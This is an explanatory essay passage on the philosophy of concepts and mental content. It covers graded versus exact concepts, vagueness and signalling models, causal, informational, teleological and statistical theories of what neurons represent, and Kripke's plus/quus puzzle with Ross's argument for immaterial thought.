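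One weakness of this evidence is that researchers often measure the degree of membership by the share of people who answer "yes", as Hampton does in the threshold model described earlier. If half of a group calls an olive a fruit, each person may be torn, or each may have a sharp boundary that differs from other people's. Only the first would show that a single person's concept is graded. Asking the same person again on another day would help, but a person who changes their answer may have moved a sharp boundary.

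### Heaps, tall men and vague signals

Vague words such as "tall" have borderline cases that no measurement would settle. They give rise to an old puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. In Hampton's version, a man who is 1 metre tall is not tall, and if a man of some height is not tall, then a man a tenth of a millimetre taller is not tall either. After 10,000 such steps, it follows that a man of 2 metres is not tall. The same argument in reverse starts with a tall man of 2 metres and leads to the conclusion that a man of 1 metre is tall.

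Someone who thinks concepts are graded can answer that truth comes in degrees. Suppose, for simplicity, that "he is not tall" is completely true at 1 metre, completely false at 2 metres, and steadily less true in between. Each added tenth of a millimetre then makes the sentence only one ten-thousandth less true, so every step looks acceptable, but after 10,000 steps the sentence is completely false.

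This answer faces a problem, because the usual rules for degrees give odd results when people combine concepts. In fuzzy set theory, the degree to which a thing is "A and B" is the lower of the degrees to which it is A and to which it is B. Laurence and Margolis describe an objection by Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith. If a striped apple is an apple to degree 0.3, it is a non-apple to degree 0.7, so it is "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3, when the degree should be zero. As Laurence and Margolis point out, a defender could adopt other rules for combining concepts, so the objection counts against one theory of degrees rather than against degrees in general.

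Another puzzle is why languages have vague words at all. Franke, Jäger and van Rooij observe in *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality* that more exact information should help two people who want the same outcome. The economist Barton Lipman argued in 2009 that vagueness generally makes communication between such people less efficient, or at best no better.

The argument relies on a simple model from the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both receive a reward if the act suits the state. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor, 2013) studies a version in which the states have an order, like temperatures, and the players receive a partial reward for an act that is nearly right.

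Suppose there are four equally likely temperatures and two signals, "cold" and "hot". The receiver's guess earns both players 1 point if it is exact, and a third of a point less for each step it is off. If the sender says "cold" for the lower two temperatures and "hot" for the upper two, the players' best average score is about 0.83. If the sender blurs the boundary by using the wrong word a quarter of the time for the two middle temperatures, their best average falls to about 0.79.

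O'Connor explains vagueness as a side effect of a useful way of learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a player who succeeds with a signal in one state becomes more likely to use it in that state only. This works badly when there are many states. In earlier simulations with eight states and no partial rewards, players failed to develop a successful system almost 60% of the time. O'Connor's players also generalise, so success with a signal at 30 degrees makes them more likely to use it at 31. They quickly develop signals that clearly apply to some states, with a range in between where either signal may occur. When there are many states and little time to learn, these players earn more than players who don't generalise, despite their vague signals.

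Franke, Jäger and van Rooij similarly conclude that vague meanings naturally evolve among cooperating agents with limited rationality. Franke and Correia (2016), in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, also treat vagueness as a by-product, which arises when learners copy each other imprecisely. Others think vagueness is useful in itself. *Explaining vague language* (2024) discusses a model in which a vague expression is the best way for a speaker to convey the shape of their uncertainty. For example, a person who glimpsed a crowd and says "about twenty" indicates that 20 is a good guess and that 23 is more likely than 40. This is compatible with Lipman's result, because the speaker's knowledge is uncertain.

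The models give good reasons to expect vagueness in words such as "hot" and "tall", but not in every word. O'Connor's model depends on similar states calling for similar acts. Bringing a light jacket on a day that calls for a thick one is nearly right. But if a game rewards players for sorting numbers into odd and even, 7 is no closer to being even than 3 is, so a learner who generalised from 7 to its neighbour 8 would be wrong.

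### Why some odd numbers seem odder than others

The main objection to this view comes from experiments by Armstrong and colleagues. Their subjects rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they judged "odd number" to be well defined. If better and worse examples show that a concept is graded, concepts with exact definitions should not have them. The researchers compared four categories from earlier studies (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) with four that seemed well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

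They collected ratings, in which people judged 8 a better even number than 34, and also timed people verifying that items belonged to the categories. People were faster for the better examples, whether or not the category was well defined. Concepts with exact definitions therefore showed both of the main signs of a graded concept.

According to Laurence and Margolis, when the researchers asked directly, all the subjects said that "even number" was all-or-none, and many said the same of categories such as fruit. This is evidence against the reply that people really do think of 8 as more even than 34.

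The experiments therefore separate typicality from membership. Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality mostly reflects the usual signs that something belongs to a category. Grey hair and a habit of baking cookies are signs that a woman is a grandmother, but they don't make her one. Tina Turner was a grandmother even though she didn't fit this stereotype.

The results show that graded ratings can't settle whether "fruit" has an exact definition, since concepts with exact definitions produce such ratings too. Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000), in *What some effects might not be*, argue that response times are more informative. They found that for well-defined categories, the faster answers were explained by how strongly people associate an item with the category, and typicality had no reliable effect once they controlled for this and for familiarity. For natural categories the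 pattern was the opposite. If they are right, typicality effects may be good evidence that "fruit" is a graded concept, while the similar effects for "odd number" have another cause.

A defender of the graded view could go further and deny that people have exact concepts even of numbers. In *Towards an Ecology of Vagueness*, Correia and Franke cite Bertrand Russell's 1923 argument that all words are vague when humans use them, including the words of logic. Experiments by the psychologist Gary Lupyan seem to support this position. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), he found that even with no time limit, some educated adults classed 798 as odd, and people often refused to count scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, as triangles. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798.

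However, UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) reports that Lupyan's participants made these mistakes even when they could state the exact rule, that only the last digit matters. A person who knows the rule and calls 798 odd has made an error by their own standard. The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that people apply exact concepts unreliably, but they are weak evidence that the concepts themselves are vague. The belief that 400 is more even is harder to dismiss as a slip, but someone can have a false belief about evenness without having a different concept of it.

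### Whether perception itself is vague

If perception is vague, graded detectors might have vague contents before any word or concept is involved. Philosophers who think some experiences are vague point to blurred vision, colours in dim light, and a glance at a speckled hen, which seems to have many speckles but no particular number.

One argument for this starts with a glance at a hen with 50 speckles that gives someone an accurate impression of how many there are. If the hen had 49 speckles and the experience were exactly the same, it would presumably still be accurate. If the hen had 5, the same experience would be inaccurate. But there seems to be no exact number at which the experience becomes inaccurate, just as there seems to be no exact height at which a man becomes tall.

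An opponent could say that the experience represents an exact range, such as 40 to 60, and that the viewer just can't tell where the range ends. The experience would then be unspecific but not vague. Du (2025) argues in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception* that two standard accounts don't fit what vague experiences are like. On the first, an experience represents a general property, such as being reddish, without representing an exact shade. On the second, it assigns different degrees of confidence to different possibilities.

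Many philosophers hold that what an experience is like is closely tied to what it represents. In *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*, Perkins and Bayne argue that this can't be true if perceptual representation is vague and conscious experience is precise, although both claims are attractive. Someone who accepts that perception is vague must therefore deny either that experience is precise or that what it is like is closely tied to what it represents.

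Vague perception of number doesn't imply vague number concepts. Someone who glances at the hen may be unable to tell whether it has 49 or 50 speckles but can still be sure that the number is either odd or even, so the exactness of that thought must come from something other than the precision of the glance.

### Which concepts the graded view fits

The view works well for "chair". Some chairs are better examples than others, people may disagree about things such as bar stools, and it is hard to see what discovery would settle every case. A detector that responds more strongly the more an object resembles a typical chair would capture nearly all of the concept.

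The view must still allow for mistakes. Laurence and Margolis imagine a woman in the Amazon who takes a snake-shaped vine for a snake. A defender who wants to call this a mistake can't equate degree of membership in a category with the strength of the neural response.

"Triangle" and "grandmother" fit this view less well. A hand-drawn figure with slightly curved sides can be a borderline triangle, but a figure in geometry either has three straight sides or doesn't. "Grandmother" may have some unclear cases, since people can disagree about whether a stepmother's mother counts. These cases come from uncertainty about "mother" and "parent", not grey hair, so a detector that responded more strongly the more someone looked like a typical grandmother would be graded along the wrong dimension.

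Many other concepts have no typical examples for a detector to track. Laurence and Margolis take one such concept from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists". People can understand this phrase without any idea of what such grandmothers are usually like, and anyone who understands its parts can work out whether a given woman qualifies.

A compromise is that concepts have two components. A graded component allows quick recognition from typical signs, and a core determines whether something really belongs to the category. Armstrong and colleagues considered a theory of this kind, and it explains why people can rate some odd numbers as better examples than others and still know that oddness has no degrees. Graded neurons would still be important, since they could support the quick recognition.

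The compromise works best when people know a definition that could serve as the core, as they do for "odd number", but for many concepts they don't. Laurence and Margolis give the example of smallpox, which people once attributed to evil spirits and recognised by symptoms that some cases lack and some other illnesses share. If those people were nevertheless thinking about the same disease that doctors later identified, neither their definition nor their typical examples determined what their concept applied to.

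## The view that function or cause fixes meaning, not the response profile

People who blamed smallpox on evil spirits may have been thinking about the same disease as later doctors. If so, a likely reason is that the disease caused their thoughts. Many philosophers base theories of content on such connections between states in the head and things in the world. On these theories, a cell that misses some dogs and fires for some foxes can still mean "dog" if it has the right connection to dogs. It is hard to explain which connection is the right one without relying on the notion of meaning.

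### Why a cell that means whatever activates it is never wrong

The simplest theory is that a cell means whatever makes it fire. But then a cell that fires in response to both dogs and distant foxes would mean "dog or fox" and could never be wrong. The theory can't solve this problem, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem in 1984 because a disjunction is a list joined by "or".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other possible but unwanted causes of the cell's firing, including an electrode, a dose of LSD, and a question about what kind of animal is called Fido. Even when a dog makes the cell fire, it does so through a pattern of light on the retina, so why doesn't the cell mean "dog-like pattern on the retina"? Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat this as a separate difficulty, the distality problem. A theory has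 to rule out foxes and also pick out the right link in the causal chain from the dog to the cell.

One early answer, from Dennis Stampe, was to count only what makes the cell fire in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This excludes foxes seen from far away. But even in good light, dogs act on the cell through the retina, so the answer doesn't explain why the cell means "dog" and not the pattern on the retina. It also doesn't explain why the cell means "dog" and not "dog in good light".

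### Certainty and learning

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) sets a stricter condition. As Rupert (2018) explains in *Representation and mental representation*, a response *r* carries the information that *s* only if

*P*(*s* | *r*) = 1,

where *s* is the smallest set of possibilities such that one of them must be present when *r* occurs. If the dog cell sometimes fires to foxes, its firing doesn't make a dog certain, so at best it carries the information "dog or fox". For a cell with graded selectivity, the set has to include everything that ever activates it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, add that it is extremely difficult to find any two states in nature of which one makes the other certain.

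Dretske accepted that information in this sense is never false, and he used learning to explain error. In Rupert's example, a state becomes active for cows and sometimes for horses, and it leads a person in a barn to fetch a milking stool. Fetching the stool succeeds only when the animal is a cow, and each success strengthens the link between the state and the action. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, so it is wrong when a horse activates it.

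Fodor objected to an earlier version of this idea, in which content becomes fixed when training ends. Suppose a learner first sees a fox just after training, and the dog cell fires. The cell would also have fired if the fox had appeared a day earlier, during training, so Fodor asks why we shouldn't conclude that the learner has learned to detect dogs or foxes, rather than only dogs. A teacher may have had only dogs in mind, but appealing to the teacher's intentions would presuppose meaning, which the theory is supposed to explain.

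The version based on success does better when foxes are around, because treating a fox as a dog may fail. But if the learner never meets a fox, every animal that brings success is both a dog and a dog-like animal, so the successes don't determine whether the content is "dog" or "dog-like animal".

### Foxes that depend on dogs

Fodor's own solution compares a cell's causes with one another. He argued that foxes activate the dog cell only because dogs do, while dogs would activate it even if foxes didn't. This is his theory of asymmetric dependence. In terms of our cell, it means "dog" if three conditions hold:

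- It is a law that dogs make the cell fire.
- Anything else that makes the cell fire does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not true.
- This dependence holds at the time of firing, and is not just a fact about how the cell came to respond.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The second deals with the disjunction problem. Foxes activate the cell only because dogs do, so breaking the link between dogs and the cell would also break the link between "dogs or foxes" and the cell. But the "dogs or foxes" link could break without breaking the dog link. The theory also puts no limit on how many dogs the cell may miss or how many foxes may activate it.

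It is much less clear that real neurons meet the second condition. An electrode can make a neuron fire whether or not dogs can. Foxes also seem to activate the dog cell because of their own muzzles, ears and legs. If every dog looked like a sheep, dogs would stop activating the cell but foxes would still activate it. The cell's responses to both animals depend on the dog-like look, so the theory seems to favour "dog-like shape" as the cell's content. One could reply that foxes activate the cell only when someone mistakes them for dogs, but this assumes that the cell already means "dog".

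### What a state is for

A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have argued that representations have functions of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, some rabbits happen to have neurons that tend to fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs find these rabbits less often, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. The neurons now have the function of registering dogs, and firing in response to a stuffed dog is an error.

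Such a detector can be wrong most of the time. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, imagine two frogs that live among flies and inedible pellets. The cautious frog has a single state for "fly or pellet". This state is never wrong, and the frog eats whatever activates it. The risk-taking frog has separate states for flies and pellets, but sometimes confuses them, and eats only when its "fly" state is active. It does better than the cautious frog if

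*c* × *s*ₚ × (1 − *e*ₚ) > *b* × *s*ᶠ × *e*ᶠ,

where *c* is the cost of eating a pellet, *b* is the benefit of eating a fly, *s* is the probability that a pellet (p) or a fly (f) is present, and *e* is the chance of mistaking it for the other. In one of their examples the cost is 80, the benefit is 2, and pellets are present five-eighths of the time and flies one-eighth. Suppose the frog confuses each with the other 30% of the time. The left side is then 35 and the right side 0.075, so the risk-taking frog does far better, although about 68% of its "fly" responses are to pellets. Natural selection can therefore favour a detector that is usually wrong over one that never is. The calculation takes it for granted that the state means "fly", though, so it doesn't help to explain why it does.

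Critics doubt that natural selection can settle what the neurons mean. The same rabbits that freeze at dogs freeze at anything dog-like, so their survival doesn't determine which of the two their neurons represent. Millikan and Neander replied that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't, so avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success. Nicholas Agar answered that avoiding predators would then explain it even better. He has a point, since foxes eat rabbits too, and if the neurons mean "predator", firing in response to a fox is not a mistake.

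A frog that snaps at flies raises the same question, because its visual state could mean "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food". Millikan looks mainly at the systems that use the state, and those systems need food. In her later work, Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving. Usher (2004) notes in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that a frog might even have different states for flies and mosquitoes, and that a theory based only on use couldn't separate their contents if the frog just eats both.

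In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea chooses between candidate meanings by asking which correlation most directly explains how a system achieves the outcomes that selection or learning has stabilised. The rabbit's neurons correlate with dog-like shapes, but this is useful only because the shapes correlate with dogs, so the correlation with dogs is the better explanation. This is a good reason to prefer "dog" to "dog-like shape", but a weaker one to prefer "dog" to "predator", since a dog that didn't hunt would be no danger to the rabbit.

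Usher has two more general objections to theories based on evolution. They have trouble with learned concepts, such as the concept of a football, because nobody inherits a detector for footballs. They also imply that a creature formed by accident in a swamp, with a brain exactly like yours, would have no beliefs, because its states would have no history. Appealing to functions acquired through learning helps with the first objection, but it still leaves the swamp creature without beliefs until it has learned something.

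### Theories built for noisy cells

Statistical theories again base meaning on a cell's responses, but they compare how strongly different things drive the cell instead of listing everything that activates it. They allow for misses and false alarms from the start.

The simplest comes from Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*. It covers basic mental terms for natural kinds, meaning kinds that matter to science, such as horses. Suppose that *t* is such a term and *K* is a kind. The success rate of *K* for *t* is

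(number of times a *K* has caused *t*) / (number of times a *K* has caused any term).

The term refers to the kind with the highest success rate at causing it. Rupert points out that horses may cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, because conversation and memory cause most of the others. But perhaps 99% of the thoughts that horses cause are "horse" thoughts. Cows rarely cause "horse" thoughts, so the term refers to horses. The theory applies only when the person's intentions play no part in fixing the reference, which may limit it to early concepts such as an infant's "object".

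Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) compares cells as well as causes. A response *R*ᵢ represents a thing *S*ᵢ if, for every other thing *S*ⱼ and every other response *R*ⱼ,

*P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ᵢ) > *P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) and *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ) > *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ⱼ).

The dog cell meets the first condition if dogs are more likely than anything else to activate it. It meets the second if a dog is more likely to be present when this cell fires than when any other cell does. A general mammal cell might also respond more to dogs than to other animals, but it would fail the second condition because its firing would be a weaker sign of a dog.

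Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, proposes that a neural response refers to the causes on which it depends most, statistically, across all stimulus conditions. He excludes causes within the nervous system and measures dependence by mutual information. Roche and Sober point out that two quantities have this name. For a single response and a single thing it is log[*P*(*R* | *S*)/*P*(*R*)]. Since *P*(*R*) is the same whatever *S* is, this ranks a cell's possible contents in the same order as *P*(*R* | *S*). The usual quantity in information theory is an average over every combination of response and stimulus, including silence and absent dogs:

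*I*(*S*;*R*) = Σ *P*(*s*,*r*) log₂[*P*(*s*,*r*)/(*P*(*s*)*P*(*r*))].

Roche and Sober interpret Eliasmith in the first way, but his appeal to the joint distribution of causes and responses fits the second.

Eliasmith explains error as a mismatch between what neurons depend on most strongly on one occasion and what they depend on most strongly across all conditions. If a cat activates the "dog" neurons, their strongest dependence is on the cat on that occasion, but on dogs across all conditions.

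To see how the theories differ, suppose a dog cell fires to 90% of dogs, 40% of foxes and 5% of cats, and there are no other animals. A separate fox cell fires to 80% of foxes, 10% of dogs and 5% of cats. Suppose also that every animal activates some cell of this kind, so Rupert's success rates equal these percentages. The table shows what the dog cell means in two places under each theory, including the crude theory that a cell means whatever is most often present when it fires.

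| Theory | Town: 50% dogs, 10% foxes, 40% cats | Countryside: 10% dogs, 60% foxes, 30% cats |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's certainty | "dog, fox or cat", since all three activate the cell | the same |
| Most common cause | "dog" (88% of responses) | "fox" (70% of responses) |
| Rupert | "dog" (90%, against 40% for foxes) | the same |
| Usher | "dog" (highest response rate; a dog is present 88% of the time, against 33% for the fox cell) | "dog" (highest response rate; 26% against 2%) |
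| Eliasmith, single-pair information | "dog" (0.82 bits) | "dog" (1.38 bits) |
| Eliasmith, average information | "dog" (0.50 bits, against 0.47 for "dog or fox") | "dog or fox" (0.15 bits, against 0.11 for "dog") |
| Fodor | "dog", if foxes and cats activate the cell only because dogs do | the same |
| Function | whatever selection or learning gave the cell the function of indicating | the same, unless life there changes the function |

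In the countryside, foxes cause 70% of the cell's responses, but on Rupert's and Usher's theories the cell still means "dog", because these theories use the probability of the response given the animal. The response rate for "dog or fox" is an average of the rates for dogs and foxes, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. In town it is 82%, below the 90% for dogs. A theory that uses the probability of the animal given the response has the problem of favoring broader categories. When the cell fires in town, the probability of a dog is 88% and the probability of a dog or a fox is 96%, and adding more animals can never lower this figure.

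If average mutual information determines what a cell means, moving the dog cell to the countryside changes its meaning. Eliasmith could reply that the fox cell depends more strongly on foxes than the dog cell does, so foxes can't be part of what the dog cell refers to. He gives a similar answer about cats. But this reply wouldn't work for a brain without a fox cell.

### Narrower contents and spare cells

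Averaging also causes trouble for Rupert and Usher. If the cell fires to 98% of Labradors and 90% of dogs overall, "Labrador" is a better candidate for its content than "dog". Whenever a cell responds more to some dogs than to others, some group of dogs will have a higher rate than dogs in general. Rupert can exclude many such groups because they are not natural kinds. But then the content is exact because of the list of candidates, since the statistics alone would favour the dogs the cell responds to most often.

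On Usher's theory, at most one cell can represent a given thing, which is a problem because brains probably have very many cells for each familiar thing. Suppose a second dog cell fires to 90% of dogs, 10% of foxes and 20% of cats. In town, the first cell's firing indicates a dog 88% of the time and the second's 83%, so only the first represents dogs. In the countryside, the figures are 26% for the first and 43% for the second, so only the second does. The first cell therefore stops meaning "dog" when the animals around it change, although its responses stay the same. Artiga and Sebastián consider allowing ties, but real cells would rarely tie exactly.

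They also describe a predator that avoids bees. Droneflies are harmless but look like bees, and in this example both activate the predator's warning state 60% of the time. If 60% of these insects are droneflies, most warnings are false. The state surely means something like "bee", because nothing else explains why the predator avoids harmless food. But bees are no more likely to activate it than droneflies are, so the state fails Usher's first condition.

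Rupert has suggested that a term with roughly equal success rates for two kinds refers to both. The warning would then mean "bee or dronefly", and the predator would never be wrong. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that we can't use statistics to distinguish an ambiguous state from one that is regularly mistaken.

This is a strong objection when two things activate a cell equally well. But they go too far when they suggest that such theories make content depend mainly on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state means. Usher's first condition doesn't depend on frequencies, and in the table the dog cell keeps its meaning even though most of its responses in the countryside are false alarms.

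### Dog or dog-like shape

The distality problem is harder for statistical theories. Suppose the dog cell fires whenever a dog-like pattern falls on the retina, and never otherwise. If 90% of dogs produce the pattern, the cell's response rate is 90% for dogs and 100% for the pattern, so on these theories the cell means the pattern. Noise doesn't help, because if dogs affect the cell only through the pattern, the response rate for dogs is an average of the rate with the pattern and the lower rate without it, which can't exceed the rate with the pattern.

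Roche and Sober prove a general version of this result. They take eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and form 240 combinations of them. Some theories can solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none can solve both, even though a theory passed if it gave the right answer for just one set of probabilities. They did find another, unusual theory that passes both tests by comparing the squares of probabilities, but it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem. They still think the approach is worth pursuing.

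Eliasmith avoids part of the problem by excluding causes inside the nervous system. But this excludes too much, because some neurons do represent states of the body or brain. It also fails to exclude "dog-like thing", which is outside the nervous system, as the dog is. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that statistical theories need the notion of function. A state may correlate best with a shape and still have the function of indicating an animal, but then the correlation no longer explains much of the content.

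They also object that correlations are everywhere. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but a tree doesn't think about how old it is. Even if a statistical theory correctly explained why a cell means "dog" and not "fox", it wouldn't explain why the cell means anything. In a later answer to this problem, Rupert also goes beyond correlation, arguing that a detector becomes a mental representation when it helps to guide intelligent behaviour in a system that learns.

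### What recordings leave open

Neuroscientists face a practical version of this problem when they decide what a neuron does. In a 2023 paper, *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?*, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein argue that a neuron's responses alone can't settle the question. If researchers choose the hypothesis that best predicts its activity, they can reach absurd conclusions, such as that retinal neurons represent touch. You usually see your hand approach a cup just before your fingers feel it, so some activity in the retina predicts touch, but nobody concludes that the retina's purpose is to report touch. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think researchers must also consider what purpose the neurons serve in the animal, and they grant that this judgment may be more subjective than a measure of fit.

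The argument is against assuming that whatever predicts a neuron's response is what the neuron represents. Recordings are still useful, since a neuron that never responds to anything about dogs is unlikely to be a dog detector.

Eliasmith makes a similar point about neuroscientists, who often show that neurons fire when an animal sees a dog and conclude that the neurons represent dogs. He thinks they also need to identify a decoding, a way for the rest of the brain to recover the information. But one population of neurons allows many decodings. If it carries an object's position *x*, for example, other neurons can compute *x*² from it. Eliasmith's rule is to choose the quantity from which all the other decoded quantities follow, and to prefer quantities that other sciences use, which favours position over position squared. The second criterion depends on the scientist's theories as well as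 on the neurons.

Training can also change a neuron's responses. Usher describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which some cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys first responded to cats and then, after the task changed, to long-legged animals. He argues that a historical theory implies the cells still mean "cat", while his own theory implies, more plausibly, that they now mean "long-legged animal". A defender of learned functions could answer that the new training gave the cells a new function. To check this, researchers would have to find out whether the monkeys' choices now depend on the cells' activity, since the change in responses alone doesn't show that.

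### How exact the content can be

On Eliasmith's theory, imprecise neurons limit how exact a representation's content can be. He imagines a person who has seen a black dog and then tries to pick out its exact shade from colour swatches. At some point the person will choose wrongly, because neurons carry only a limited amount of information. He therefore prefers to call representations better or worse, and thinks that "right" and "wrong" make sense only relative to a chosen level of precision. This fits the graded view well, but it is hard to see how a population of such neurons could mean "odd number" exactly.

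Theories based on function don't have this limit. If a cell's function is to indicate dogs, it makes an error whenever it responds to a fox or fails to respond to a dog, however often this happens. Its content could therefore have an exact boundary even if the cell responds in degrees. But the function is only as exact as the history that produced it. If the animal's ancestors never met a dog-wolf hybrid, or if mistaking one for a dog never affected their survival, that history doesn't settle whether the cell's content includes hybrids. On this view, the content can be definite for the animals that affected survival and vague for the rest.

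Numbers pose a different problem because they don't cause anything, so the number three can't affect your eyes the way three dogs can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, and that mathematical concepts may get their meaning in another way, perhaps from their role in reasoning. "Odd" might then get its meaning from how people apply it, by checking the last digit or dividing by two. But people have only done this for a limited range of numbers, so defenders of this view must explain why people mean oddness and not some rule that differs from it only for numbers nobody has considered. Saul Kripke made this difficulty famous.

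## The argument that no physical response can fix an exact meaning

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

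All your past answers fit both functions. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 quus 2 are both 4. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you meant quus all along, 5 agrees with your past use of the word.

Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some largest number they have added, and the sceptic can say that plus and quus differ only beyond it. If you reply that you learned a general rule, such as counting two piles of marbles together, the sceptic will ask whether by "counting" you meant something that differs from ordinary counting for very large piles. Even if you had once thought the words "I mean plus, not quus", you would still have to say what you meant by them.

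According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets you have perfect access to every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, so the problem isn't that you have forgotten what you meant. If you still can't find a fact that makes "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same reasoning would apply to every other word and to what you mean now, a conclusion Kripke himself found intolerable.

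### Ross's argument

The philosopher James Ross used the same kind of case to argue that thought is partly immaterial. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, accepted that nothing physical could make "plus" mean addition, but he was sure that people do add. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

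1. Some thinking, such as squaring a number, has one definite form, which excludes every incompatible form.
2. Every physical process fits many incompatible forms equally well, so no physical process has one definite form.
3. Therefore, such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

The word "wholly" matters because Feser, who writes in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, thinks that human thought normally needs brain activity but also needs something more. Evidence that brain damage impairs thought therefore doesn't count against his view.

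In support of the first premise, Ross points out that squaring a number takes more than getting the right answer. Someone who adds 8 and 8 gets 16, but hasn't squared 4. To square 4, you have to do something that would give the right result for any other number too, if you made no mistakes. Ross makes the same point about logic. When you reason from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", you use a form called modus ponens, which is valid because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the sentences are about. Ross argues that if your reasoning were indefinite between modus ponens and a form that sometimes fails, it wouldn't be valid even on this one occasion.

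For the second premise, he compares a physical process to a set of points through which one can draw many curves. Suppose a machine has turned 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9. These results fit *N*², but they also fit

*N*² + (*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)(*N* − 3),

which gives 22 for 4. If the machine then turns 4 into 16, we can multiply the extra term by (*N* − 4). The new function fits all four results, but gives 49 for 5. However many results we collect, we can always find another function that fits them.

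Kripke's sceptic would conclude that there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross concludes that it computes none of the candidate functions, because adding must rule out doing anything incompatible with adding. On his view a calculator "adds the way puppets walk", meaning that it only simulates addition.

The physicist Robert Oerter objected that the same reasoning would show that a person can't add either. Feser (2013) replies that this follows only if the person is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Feser is right that the argument is consistent, but its conclusion is only that something non-physical makes a person's thought definite, with no explanation of how.

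### Why a perfect detector wouldn't help

Ross's argument would apply even to a cell that never made a mistake. It is easy to confuse with a simpler argument based on the errors that real detectors make. The dog cell described earlier misses some dogs and fires to some foxes, so one might doubt that it could mean exactly "dog".

Suppose an adding machine gives a wrong answer once in a million sums. If we run three such machines with independent errors and take the majority answer, it will be wrong at most about three times in a trillion. The extra machines reduce the noise, but they don't reduce the number of functions that fit the results, which still match addition and a quus-like function equally well.

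Similarly, if a cell has fired to every dog so far and to nothing else, its record fits both "dog" and "dog until the year 2100 and cat from then on". This example adapts one by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if considered before a certain time and blue if considered later. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, which also learn from a limited set of examples.

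Even an infinite record might not fix an exact meaning. If a machine added every possible pair of even numbers, its answers would still fit functions that differ from addition for odd numbers. Some different concepts also apply to exactly the same things, like "has a heart" and "has kidneys" in the earlier example. Feser borrows a mathematical example from the philosopher John Haldane. Triangles and closed figures with three straight sides are the same figures, but thinking of a figure's angles differs from thinking of its sides.

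Machines can also break down, which makes the problem worse. A machine that prints 5 for 68 + 57 could be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine, and one that prints 125 could be a working adding machine or a faulty quus machine. Kripke points out that we can't call an output a malfunction until we know which program the machine is running, which is what we are trying to find out. Asking the programmer doesn't solve this, because we would then need to know what the programmer meant.

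Ross grants that physical laws are idealisations, since no object really falls in a perfect vacuum, but says that his argument doesn't depend on this. Feser is less careful to separate his argument from the point about imperfection. He imagines that thinking about circles produces a circular pattern of activity in the brain, and objects that the pattern would be imperfect, so it could equally count as an oval or a figure with 1,000 sides. But a pattern can mean "circle" without being circular, just as the word "circle" does. Feser replies that words are even less able to fix a meaning, because nothing in their physical properties connects them to what they mean. This is a better argument, but it doesn't depend on the pattern being imperfect. Combining many noisy neurons might answer the worry about unreliable detectors, but answering Ross requires some fact that favours one meaning over its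 rivals.

### What a person would answer

How you are disposed to answer might fix what you mean by "plus", because it includes answers you haven't given yet. If you would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, you don't mean the version of quus that gives 5. But Kripke's sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for you to add. At one digit a second, you would need about 32,000 years to read a number with a trillion digits. You would die before you finished reading the sum, so you aren't disposed to give any answer to it.

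The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers this by comparing a person's dispositions to a glass's fragility. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. Likewise, you might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, even though you will never have the chance. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that you could become world champion with the brain you have.

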